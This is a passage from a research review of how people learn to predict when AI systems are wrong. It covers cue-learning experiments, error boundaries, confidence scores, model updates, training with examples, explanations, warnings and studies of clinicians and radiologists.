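These errors understate how fully participants recovered, because the second formula's answers are more spread out. If all combinations of cues were equally common, someone who always guessed 25 would have a typical error of about 9.4 before the change and 12.3 after it. Relative to this baseline, participants on average did slightly better at the end than just before the change, though some did not improve at all after the change.

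The limited-capacity model best described 67% of participants, and the plain delta rule only 2%. A model in which people learn more slowly as they gain practice best described another 25%. When the researchers fitted the models to the first 200 trials and used them to predict the rest, the limited-capacity model was best for only 45%. A Bayesian model also did about as well, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how people learn.

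People whose AI system has been updated face a similar problem. They still weigh cues as they learned to with the old version, so a better system may at first make their forecasts worse, and they need to see new outcomes to recover. They also have less information than the participants did. They may not know that the system has changed, and they rarely see an outcome after every case. Visible cues only partly predict AI errors, whereas the cartoon creature's features determined the answer exactly.

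### Learning an error boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used a game in which the only useful thing to learn was when an AI fails. The AI, called Marvin, labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Workers recruited online could accept each label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing paid nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random to keep workers from learning to spot defects themselves.

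One worker, for example, learned in stages that Marvin failed on all small circles. After a costly mistake, the worker stopped accepting its labels for small red circles but kept accepting them for small blue ones. After further losses, the worker rejected those too. After one more mistake with a red circle, the worker rejected labels for small circles of either colour and made no more mistakes. The worker's first rule was too narrow, but a rule can also be too broad, such as rejecting labels for all small objects.

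Bansal and colleagues varied how simple Marvin's error boundary was (its parsimony), how cleanly it separated errors from correct answers (its stochasticity) and how many features workers could see. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider. For a given number of visible features, they earned more when the one failing combination contained more features, because Marvin's errors were then more specific.

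The boundary was harder to learn when Marvin's failures were partly random, especially when it could fail on both sides. Workers made better choices as the game went on when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the boundary and on none outside. When it failed on 85% inside and 15% outside, only about half of the workers chose correctly, and they hardly improved.

The low payoff may partly explain the second result. If Marvin never fails outside the boundary, accepting its label there earns 4 cents. If it fails 15% of the time there, accepting earns only 1 cent on average, so a worker who always pressed "compute" would lose little. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the quarter of workers with the lowest scores to remove spam. Some of those discarded may have tried to learn the boundary and failed, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was.

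### Learning how a particular system fails

Real systems can behave in ways that are harder to describe than "fails on small circles". In the 2018 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 280 people predicted how a system would answer questions about pictures. Each participant saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures. After each of the first 50 pictures, some participants found out how the system had answered. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

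| Prediction | No feedback | After feedback | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system will be right | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always predict "right") |
| The system's exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (its most common answer to that question) |

Participants learned, for example, that the system often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. They also learned that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" and was bad at counting people.

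The exact-answer scores are the stronger evidence that people learned to use the pictures, because they beat the score from always giving the system's most common answer to the question. The forecasts of success could have improved just because participants learned how often the system was right on each question. For example, if it was right on only a quarter of the pictures for one question, a participant could score 75% by always predicting failure.

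Explanations did not significantly improve either kind of prediction, with or without feedback. Some participants saw a chart of the system's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. Others saw maps of the parts of the picture that had influenced the system. The chart may have contained too little information to predict success well. A program trained on the same five confidence values predicted success with only 61% accuracy, while one trained on the values for all 1,000 answers reached 81%.

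People can learn quickly to interpret a confidence score if it is informative. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch brief animations of coloured dots and judge whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful cue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of the 50 trials whether their judgement was correct. In one group, the AI's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. In the other three groups, its confidence was either too high, too low, or reversed, with high confidence meaning that the AI was probably wrong.

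| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fair guide | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted to an AI's exaggerated or understated confidence within a few dozen trials, but many struggled when the meaning of its confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. A model fitted to their choices suggests that they had stopped relying on the AI's confidence but had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

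This task was unusually easy to learn, because someone who knew what the confidence scores meant could be right 97% of the time. When stated confidence is uninformative, as in SciPredict, practice can only teach users to ignore it.

When there are several cues, people learn some more easily than others. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people French recordings with machine translations into English. For each of 16 passages, participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator so that a program could answer a question about the passage. They lost points if they missed a critical error, and each sentence they sent reduced their reward.

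Participants with good or moderate French came closer to the best possible score with practice, but those with little French did not. Participants improved most on passages with incomplete or unnatural English and on those with noisy or similar-sounding speech. They did worst on topic-related errors. The system was weaker on sports than on science, and participants knew every passage would be about one or the other.

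Han and colleagues suggest that participants had trouble recognising the topic. Topic may also have been less useful in this task because all the sentences in a passage usually share the same topic. People who know that a passage is about sport can tell that it is risky, but not which sentence is wrong. The comparison between cues is tentative because only 11 passages contained a critical error, and these errors were of four kinds. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from participants getting used to the scoring.

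### Learning how often a system is right

A system's reliability can also change without any visible cue, for instance when a sensor becomes noisy. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) used data from 240 students in three earlier experiments to study how people track such changes. The students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, they learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning, in some cases from 95% to 55%. Its errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so students could learn how often it failed but not which ships it would get wrong.

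The model that fitted best overall uses two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. A person goes by the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case she switches to the fast one. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.38, and the average threshold was 0.35. Someone with these values who starts out thinking that the aid is 80% reliable would respond as follows:

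| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Error | 78% | 50% | 78% |
| Second error | 75% | 31% | 31% |
| Success | 76% | 57% | 76% |

Two errors in a row therefore sharply reduce her confidence, and one success restores most of it. Such strong reactions to recent outcomes help if errors come in runs, as they would after a sensor breaks. They did not help in these experiments. The researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each block, so the aid was slightly less likely to be right after a success.

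Students differed a great deal. The two-speed model had the best overall fit in seven of the eight conditions, but in every condition some students' data fitted a model with no learning. Prior expectations can also persist. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, participants who had received feedback on 15 sets of trivia questions still rated an inaccurate AI about 0.2 points out of 12 higher than an equally inaccurate person.

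### Rare errors, missing feedback and first impressions

Errors were much more common in most of these experiments than in many real systems. The AI was wrong on half the trials in the dots experiment, and 11 of the 16 translated passages contained a critical error.

People learn more slowly when errors are rare. The bird app in the lens model example fails on 28% of distant photographs and 4% of near ones. After 20 photographs, five of them distant, the volunteer has an 81% chance of having seen an error on a distant bird. If a better app failed a tenth as often on both kinds, distance would still make an error seven times as likely, but she would have an 82% chance of seeing no errors in those 20 photographs. She would need about 200 to see as many errors, on average, as in 20 with the old app.

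Users also often get no feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation showed how much participants relied on the model after the first four.

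With feedback after each conversation, participants relied on a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and on a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they relied on the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they did not learn to distrust the unhelpful model. They had little chance of catching its mistakes on their own, because people in a pilot study got only 47% of these two-option questions right. The experiments measured reliance on the model in general, so they do not show whether participants could have learned which questions it gets wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors.

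Feedback can mislead people if they get it only when they check an answer. Suppose the student checks the chatbot's answers only when a question looks hard. She will learn how often it fails on hard questions but never test her belief that its answers to easy ones are safe. The mistake of trusting an AI too little can also last, as with Dreyfuss and Raux's manager who stops using one. The student could get the missing feedback by checking a few randomly chosen answers that she would normally accept, but this would take time.

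Early failures can affect people's later judgements. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes earlier work by the same researchers in which good and bad first impressions of a system influenced how people relied on it and understood it. A delta rule with a constant learning rate does not easily explain this, because each new outcome reduces the influence of older ones. At a rate of 0.03, only about a fifth of an early failure's effect would remain after 50 more cases. First impressions could last longer if people learn more slowly with practice, as a quarter of Hoffmann's participants seemed to, or if people stop using the system after an early failure.

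### When an update moves the errors

An update can make an AI system more accurate but less useful to people who have learned where the old version fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with Marvin. Halfway through a 150-round game, they raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had labelled correctly before.

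Workers earned more after the first kind of update. After the second kind, they had to learn a new error boundary, so they earned less than workers whose Marvin had not been updated.

With these payoffs, a small improvement may not be worth the disruption. Suppose a worker knows the old boundary perfectly and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. The update moves all of Marvin's errors to objects she trusts it with. If she keeps using her old rule, she earns only 0.2 cents per object. Once she has learned the new boundary, she earns 3.4 cents, which is 0.2 more than before the update. She needs 15 objects at the new rate to make up for each one she judged by the old rule. The disruption would cost less if errors were less expensive than in this game.

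Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score* to measure how much an update disrupts what users have learned. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Ordinary updates may be less disruptive, because few involve 25 times as much training data.

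Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these tests, a moderate penalty made the new classifier more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making it highly compatible could reduce accuracy more. Developers can also tailor the penalty to individual users, who may rely on a system for different kinds of cases. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) found in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

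## Experiments on teaching and displaying failure cues

People who learn only from outcomes need to see many errors, and they may have to start again when the system is updated. Researchers have therefore tried telling people directly where a system fails or showing them more information on the screen. In the lens model, such help can make a valid cue visible, correct the weight people give to a cue, or help them apply their existing weights more consistently. Some help only makes people more suspicious, without making them better at telling failures from successes.

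### Telling people how the cues work

The student who checked a chatbot's answers can illustrate the three forms of *cognitive feedback*.

| Form | What the student would learn |
|---|---|
| Task information | Hesitant answers are often wrong, hard questions matter a little, and length doesn't matter |
| Cognitive information | Her own ratings mostly follow how hard the question looks, then how long the answer is |
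| Functional validity information | Her ratings have a correlation of 0.20 with the errors |

Most of the benefit seems to come from task information. Karelaia and Hogarth cite a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor, which found that people learn more from task information than from information about their own judgements (the only form Karelaia and Hogarth call "cognitive feedback"). A plausible reason is that the student can act on task information at once. If she hears only that she relies on difficulty, she still doesn't know whether she should.

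Karelaia and Hogarth's own analysis of 163 learning tasks also provides some evidence that task information helps people learn. They compared people's first and last blocks of trials, measuring skill as matching multiplied by consistency (G × R_s). Skill rose by an average of 0.35 when people received task information and 0.28 when they received no feedback. The groups started at different skill levels, so the difference between these averages is weak evidence of an effect. After adjusting for starting level and features of the task, they found that task information reliably increased the gain in skill, while information about people's own weights did not.

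However, they do not include task information among the factors they report as improving achievement itself. This may be partly because an unpredictable criterion limits how much a gain in skill can raise achievement. With the student's R_e of 0.54, an increase of 0.10 in G × R_s would raise her achievement by only about 0.05.

*Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue* (1974) compared feedback about cues with feedback about outcomes. In the experiment, 96 people sorted human-like figures into categories using four facial cues. Depending on their group, they learned whether they had been right, the correct category, the value of each cue, or the formula that linked the cues to the categories. Those who received feedback about cues ("lens" feedback) learned more about the task, applied their knowledge with more control and judged more accurately than those who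 received feedback about outcomes. The feedback therefore improved how consistently people used the cues as well as how they weighted them. However, a formula defined the categories, so anyone who knew it could in principle work out every answer, and nobody can give a chatbot's users such a formula for its errors.

Users of an automated aid have to learn how the cues relate to the truth and also how the aid uses them. Younho Seong and Ann Bisantz studied cognitive feedback about a decision aid in an aircraft identification task. In 2008, Ellen Bass and Amy Pritchett developed a related method called human-automated judge learning. Their participants predicted conflicts between aircraft in a simplified air traffic task, first alone and then with an automated judge. In the last phase, participants predicted the automated judge's output.

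Bass and Pritchett measured how well the person and the automation each judged, how much they disagreed, how far the person moved towards the automation's judgment, and how well the person could predict it. Showing people the automation's strategy affected how much they disagreed with it and how far they moved towards it. People who were better at the task on their own were better at predicting the automation, unlike the students in the spaceship experiment, whose skill at landing made no difference.

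### Teaching with selected cases

A trainer can also show people well-chosen cases and let them work out the rule. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents such training for people who can answer a question themselves or leave it to an AI.

Their method assumes that a person who meets a new case looks for taught examples that resemble it. If she finds some, she follows their lessons and gives more weight to the closest ones. If she finds none, she falls back on habit. Each example thus covers a region of similar cases, and its radius sets how similar a case must be for the lesson to apply. A program chooses the examples as follows:

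1. It takes cases that the AI did not train on and marks, for each one, whether the AI or the person has the lower expected error.
2. It simulates how a learner's decisions would change if she studied a given example with a given radius.
3. It adds the example and radius that would reduce the simulated learner's errors most. The designer can require that most or all cases within the radius share the same best decision.
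4. It repeats the search until it has enough examples.

If every region is perfectly uniform, this step-by-step search achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement from the best possible set of examples. This guarantee applies to the simulated learner, not to real people.

The person then works through the examples one at a time. She answers the question or leaves it to the AI, then learns the right answer, the AI's answer and which choice was better. Next she sees two contrasting cases from the edge of the region, where the best choice changes, along with ten words typical of the region. Finally she writes a rule, such as "the AI is good at questions about music". Her rules stay on the screen during the test.

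Mozannar and his co-authors tested this kind of training with questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. Fifty people studied nine examples and then faced 15 new questions, seven of which the AI would get right. They could leave a question to the AI but couldn't see its answer, so they had to predict whether it would be right. A second group of 50 had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

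| | All trained people | Trained, accurate rules | Trained, inaccurate rules | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Score when answering themselves | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Score when using the AI | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 | 57.8 |
| Questions left to the AI | 55% | 53% | 59% | 49% |

Of the 50 trained people, 25 wrote accurate rules, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic, and 11 wrote irrelevant rules. A third group studied examples chosen by LIME, a method that highlights the words behind a model's answer, and did not see the contrasting cases. In that group, 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules.

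The table also allows a rough estimate of how well people forecast the AI's errors. Trained people let the AI answer about 60% of the questions it would get right and about 51% of those it would get wrong. For people with accurate rules, the figures were 61% and 47%, although following those rules exactly would have avoided nearly all of the AI's errors on the taught topics. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often didn't follow their own rules. In lens model terms, the training corrected the weights many people gave to cues but didn't make them apply those weights more consistently, even with the rules in view.

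The estimate may understate what people learned, because a person with no idea of the answer loses nothing by pressing the button, even if she expects the AI to fail. The researchers also couldn't assign people to write good rules, so those who wrote accurate ones may have done better partly because they were more careful or more able.

What people learned carried over, at least weakly, to new questions on the taught topics. People using the AI scored 43 on the two topics left out of the training, compared with 51 on the taught topics, but there were too few questions on the left-out topics to rule out chance.

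The teaching may work less well with real AI systems. Mozannar and colleagues first examined one of the best models for this task and found only a few small regions of the data where it tended to fail, which is one reason they used an invented AI in their experiment. If half of the learners missed a rule as simple as "always wrong about soccer", they would probably do worse with an AI whose right and wrong answers are not so clearly separated.

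### Describing the regions in words

Many people had trouble putting the lesson into words, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model write it for them. In the main task, participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

Researchers first recorded how well 25 people did with and without an AI's help, and when they used its answer. A program then searched for groups of similar photographs where people's habits of using or ignoring the AI's answer hurt their results the most. It compared photographs using a network that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, which are close together when the meanings are similar.

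The language model read the captions of 15 photographs inside a group and five outside it, then drafted a description of the group. The program found the outside photograph that fitted the description best and the inside one that fitted it worst, and the language model used these counterexamples to revise its draft. One group consisted of empty motorways at night. The first draft didn't mention that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two revisions using counterexamples, the description included this detail.

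Learners started with a card that gave the AI's accuracy overall and for several kinds of photograph. In each lesson they classified a photograph, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw the description of its group, the accuracy of people and the AI on that group, and more examples. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The researchers also tested a display that showed the description and a recommendation ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") whenever a case fell in one of the groups. This display should help people apply the rules more consistently, because they don't have to remember them.

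In the second task, GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice quiz questions and explained each answer in one sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. Each condition had about 50 people.

| | Traffic lights | Quiz questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
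| Training and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Training helped on the traffic-light task (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but not on the quiz. Trained people used the AI's answer on 25.5% of the photographs, up from 16.5%. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so using the AI more often would not by itself have raised their accuracy. They must have become better either at choosing when to use the AI's answer or at spotting traffic lights themselves.

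Practice could account for some of the gain. Another group practiced with feedback, on examples from an older method and without descriptions, and scored 80.4. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task can't explain the gain, because this group did not do significantly better than untrained people. But the relevant comparison is between 82.6 and 80.4, and that gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points. The lessons and the test also used photographs from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules would work for other roads or cameras.

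The recommendations did not improve results when added to the training. On the quiz, people who saw them without training scored about five points lower than those who had neither, and took six seconds longer per question. After correction, the difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that training had little room to help on the quiz because GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants, and because its explanations sometimes indicated that it could not answer.

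The card gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. That is a valid cue, but a person looking at a blurred photograph doesn't know how many lights it contains, since finding them is the task. This is a common difficulty with task information. The card would have been more useful if it had given accuracy separately for each of the AI's two answers, which people could see.

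### Confidence scores

A confidence score beside each answer can show users how uncertain the system is, provided the score is accurate. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that asking open models for their confidence gave poor estimates. Training the models on about a thousand answers graded as right or wrong was enough to beat methods that needed no training.

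In one comparison across six models, the trained estimates had an area under the curve of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.11. When Kapoor and colleagues dropped a training term that kept each model close to its original predictions, the area barely changed (0.70), but the calibration error rose to 0.30. A display using estimates trained without that term could therefore rank answers almost as well but show much less accurate probabilities.

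Kapoor and colleagues also ran a user study and conclude that the estimates inform how people use a model. That alone doesn't show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because seeing a low number may make them wary of every answer.

How much could a good confidence score be worth? Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculate this for an ideal user who always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, her own or the AI's. "Metacognitive sensitivity" is their term for the discrimination of confidence scores. If the person is right with the same probability h on every question, the accuracy of the final answers is

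h [a Φ(r) + (1 − a) Φ(r + d)] + a [1 − Φ(r)], with r = (logit h − logit a) / d − d / 2.

Here a is the AI's accuracy, and d is the difference between its average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point, and logit means log-odds. The first part of the formula covers questions where the AI's confidence is below the switch point, so the person's answer stands. The second part covers questions above the switch point that the AI answers correctly.

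Suppose a person is right 80% of the time. One AI is right 85% of the time, but its confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones (an area under the ROC curve of 0.60). Another is right only 75% of the time, but its confidence separates them well (0.90). If the person made ideal use of each AI's confidence, they would reach about 85% with the first AI and 89% with the second, because the second AI's confidence is a better guide to when to ignore its answer.

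Li and Steyvers checked the theory on noisy photographs that 145 people and 20 versions of image classifiers had labelled. The pairs' predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.92, and in some cases the less accurate partner did give the better result. But a statistical rule combined the answers and nobody looked at a display, so the results show what a person could gain by using a confidence score perfectly. In the experiment with coloured dots, people came fairly close to perfect use after a few dozen trials with feedback, but confidence was their only useful cue.

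### Saliency maps and similar images

Other displays partly show how a classifier reached its answer. A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier, and example-based explanations show other pictures related to its decision. Folke and colleagues tested both with ordinary and natural adversarial photographs, aiming to disrupt people's assumption that the classifier sees a picture as they do. Both displays helped people catch the classifier's errors. The maps helped more, and the benefits were not additive when the two were combined.

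If a map shows that a classifier relied on the sky instead of the bird, a person has a cue to an error that she could not have found in the photograph. But catching more errors doesn't show that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since odd-looking maps might make them doubt right answers too. Influence maps also did not significantly improve forecasts in the 2018 experiment with questions about pictures. The difference may lie in the task. A classifier that names one object should rely on the part of the picture that shows it, while a system that answers "no" to "Is it raining?" by default may not rely on any part that would give people a useful cue.

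Glasgow and colleagues showed one group in their baseball experiment, from the second block on, each image along with the four images that the classifier represented most similarly to it. If a picture of a cricket match appeared with four baseball pictures, a participant could guess that the classifier would call it baseball. All participants learned the classifier's answer after each image.

| Correct forecasts out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
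|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Similar images from the second block | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Someone who predicted success for every image would have scored 14. Someone who flags images as failures at random can raise her score by flagging fewer, but on average never above 14. The average of 14.3 suggests that people could partly tell failures from successes and had not simply become less suspicious. If people flagged six images each, for example, a score of 14.3 means that about 3.2 of the flags were right, compared with 2.4 in the group without similar images and 1.8 for random flags. The margin over 14 is small enough to be partly luck, but the gap between the two groups is too large for that.

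The gain carried over to new images while the display was still on the screen. Glasgow and colleagues did not remove the display to test whether people had learned anything lasting. People did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer, so they were probably taking the answer directly from the neighbours.

The display also made people worse at labelling the images themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Seeing what the classifier treats as similar apparently pulled people's own judgement towards its mistakes. This is a serious drawback for anyone who has to correct the classifier as well as predict what it will do.

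### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people acted as clinicians looking for a made-up disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. An AI gave a recommendation on 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of colours (40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment). Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

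In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither statement. The second, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| What people read | With the AI | After the AI was off |
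|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |

The warnings did not make people reject good advice. When the AI was right, errors stayed at roughly 1% to 2% in all three groups of the first experiment. People therefore became better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones, not just more cautious. But the warning contained no cue to where the AI failed. People could see the cells and do the task well unaided, so the warning probably worked by prompting them to look at the sample again. Where people can't check the answer, as with many questions to a chatbot, the same warning might only make them more suspicious.

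Vicente and Matute have weak evidence for their conclusion that emphasising the risk of error protects people more than emphasising accuracy. The group that read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the group given no information in the second half of the trials with the AI, but it did not differ significantly from the group that read "80% correct". The general warning, which gave no number, had a similar effect to the specific one.

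The AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. Participants who were told nothing about its accuracy estimated 22%, which was closer than the estimates from those who had read "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%). Yet the uninformed participants followed the AI's bad advice most often. They knew roughly how often it failed but didn't act on that when they judged the samples it got wrong.

The warning did not clearly protect people on a new kind of case. After the AI was turned off, some samples contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who had absorbed the AI's bias would classify these in the direction of its errors. Uninformed students did so 54% of the time and students who had read the "20% wrong" warning did so 45% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment gave a similar result (66% and 59%). The third added a group that worked without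 the AI throughout, and people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group.

### Frictions

Designers can also make an AI's answer slightly harder to get. Collins, Chen and colleagues did this only on topics where the user seemed better than the model (*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, 2024). A hundred people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see a language model's answer.

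Before the test, everyone took a quiz with five questions per topic. In the friction group, anyone who had beaten the model on a topic got a second button whenever they asked for its answer on that topic. With the button was a reminder of both scores out of ten and a question about whether they really wanted to see the prediction. The reminder is a form of task information, shown when people are about to use the model. Of the 53 people in the group, 49 got the reminder for mathematics, 42 for foreign policy, 12 for computer science and none for biology.

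The friction was meant to teach people a difference between topics, but it reduced requests for the model's answer on all four, including biology. People in the friction group also gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic and tended to be more confident in themselves. Collins and colleagues suggest that users may have generalised from the topics where the model was weaker. People in the trivia experiment generalised similarly.

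Final accuracy did not change significantly. That may please a teacher who wants students to think for themselves, but it is not evidence that people became better at recognising the model's errors. The reminders may also have misinformed some users, because five questions are a poor measure of knowledge. Someone who knows half of the answers in a topic will get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time. They would then read that they get eight out of ten right, and might decline help from a model that gets six.

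### A worked illustration

A user or a small team could also follow a procedure based on the lens model. In an example with invented numbers, the volunteer on the bird survey looks at 400 photographs. Before seeing the app's answer for each one, she notes whether the bird is distant, whether the light is dim, and whether she expects an error. An expert then identifies all the birds. The app got 40 wrong, and the volunteer expected errors on 60. The bird is distant in a quarter of the photographs and the light is dim in a quarter, and the two features are unrelated.

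| Cue | App wrong, with and without the cue | Cue validity | Volunteer flags, with and without the cue | Cue use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant bird | 28%, 4% | 0.35 | 18%, 14% | 0.05 |
| Dim light | 10%, 10% | 0 | 40%, 7% | 0.40 |

She relies on dim light, which doesn't help predict errors, and almost ignores distance. If she uses no other valid cue, she will flag only about 7 of the 40 errors, barely more than the 6 she would flag at random.

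Her use of light is the larger mismatch, but she should correct her use of distance first. If she only stopped looking at the light, her flags would become more random and catch no more errors. So her task information is just that the app is wrong seven times as often when the bird is distant. She might keep this on a card beside the screen.

She then logs another 400 photographs from the same survey, again before seeing the app's answers. The photographs must be new because she may remember the old ones, and because a cue can look valid in one batch by luck. Suppose she again flags 60, but this time she flags 39% of the distant birds and 7% of the near ones. If the app's failure rates are unchanged, she will catch about 12 errors instead of 7. Since she flagged the same number of photographs, she has become better at telling which answers will be wrong. If she had needed to flag about 107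 photographs to catch 12 errors, she would only have become more suspicious.

A rise from 7 errors to 12 out of 40 could be chance. The change in her cue use is much easier to establish, because she flagged 18 of 100 distant birds before and 39 of 100 after, which is very unlikely to be chance. She can therefore tell from one batch whether the card has changed her habits, and she can pool the errors from several batches to check that distance still predicts the app's failures. After an update to the app, she should estimate the cue validities again from new photographs before trusting the card.

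## Evidence from professional users, deployed systems and user reports

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online recruits who spent a short time with an unfamiliar system and lost little by misjudging it. Doctors and programmers have more knowledge, practice and at stake in their work, so they might predict an AI system's errors better. Studies of people at work also come closer to Brunswik's representative design. But people at work rarely write down what they expect from the system, and often nobody finds out whether the system was right.

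### Clinicians guessing a model's diagnosis

*Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (Tekkesinoglu and Pudas, 2024) surveyed 11 Alzheimer's disease experts in Sweden, including geriatricians, neuropsychologists and researchers. The paper's model uses 13 features, such as memory scores, brain measurements, age and gender, to classify people as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The experts first diagnosed five patients and saw the model's diagnosis of each, with an explanation. They then guessed how the model would diagnose five new patients, and were right in 35 of 55 responses (64%). Guessing at random among the three diagnoses would be right 33% of the time.

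The experts had to predict the model's output, but never had to say whether it would be wrong. Their score also doesn't show that they had learned much about the model, because an expert who simply gave her own diagnosis would have been right whenever she and the model agreed. On the first five patients, where the model was always correct, the experts' own diagnoses matched the model's in 43 of 55 responses (78%). Comparing this with their prediction score is rough because the two parts used different patients, but it gives no sign that the experts could predict the model better than they could diagnose patients.

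The reasons they gave also suggest that they expected the model to use evidence as a clinician would. For each of the two new patients with Alzheimer's disease, two experts thought brain imaging would support the model's diagnosis, but it counted against that diagnosis. For one patient with mild impairment, age and gender contributed substantially to the diagnosis, but only one expert mentioned either. These counts are very small and include only responses in which the expert had guessed the diagnosis correctly.

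In the first part of the survey, experts rejected the model's diagnosis in about eight of the 55 responses. In eight responses, the expert both rejected the model's diagnosis and misdiagnosed the patient, so nearly all the rejections, if not all, came from experts who were wrong themselves. They apparently used agreement with their own opinion as the cue, as people did in the Theta experiment. The researchers had picked five patients whom the model diagnosed correctly, so every rejection was a false alarm, and the survey doesn't measure how often these experts would catch a real error.

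### Radiologists overriding an AI system

To measure whether experts override an AI in the right cases, researchers need to know which of its answers are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues planted the errors themselves. They had 27 radiologists grade mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade for 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%, so experience gave some protection, but only partial. Because the errors were planted, the radiologists could not have learned where a real system tends to fail.

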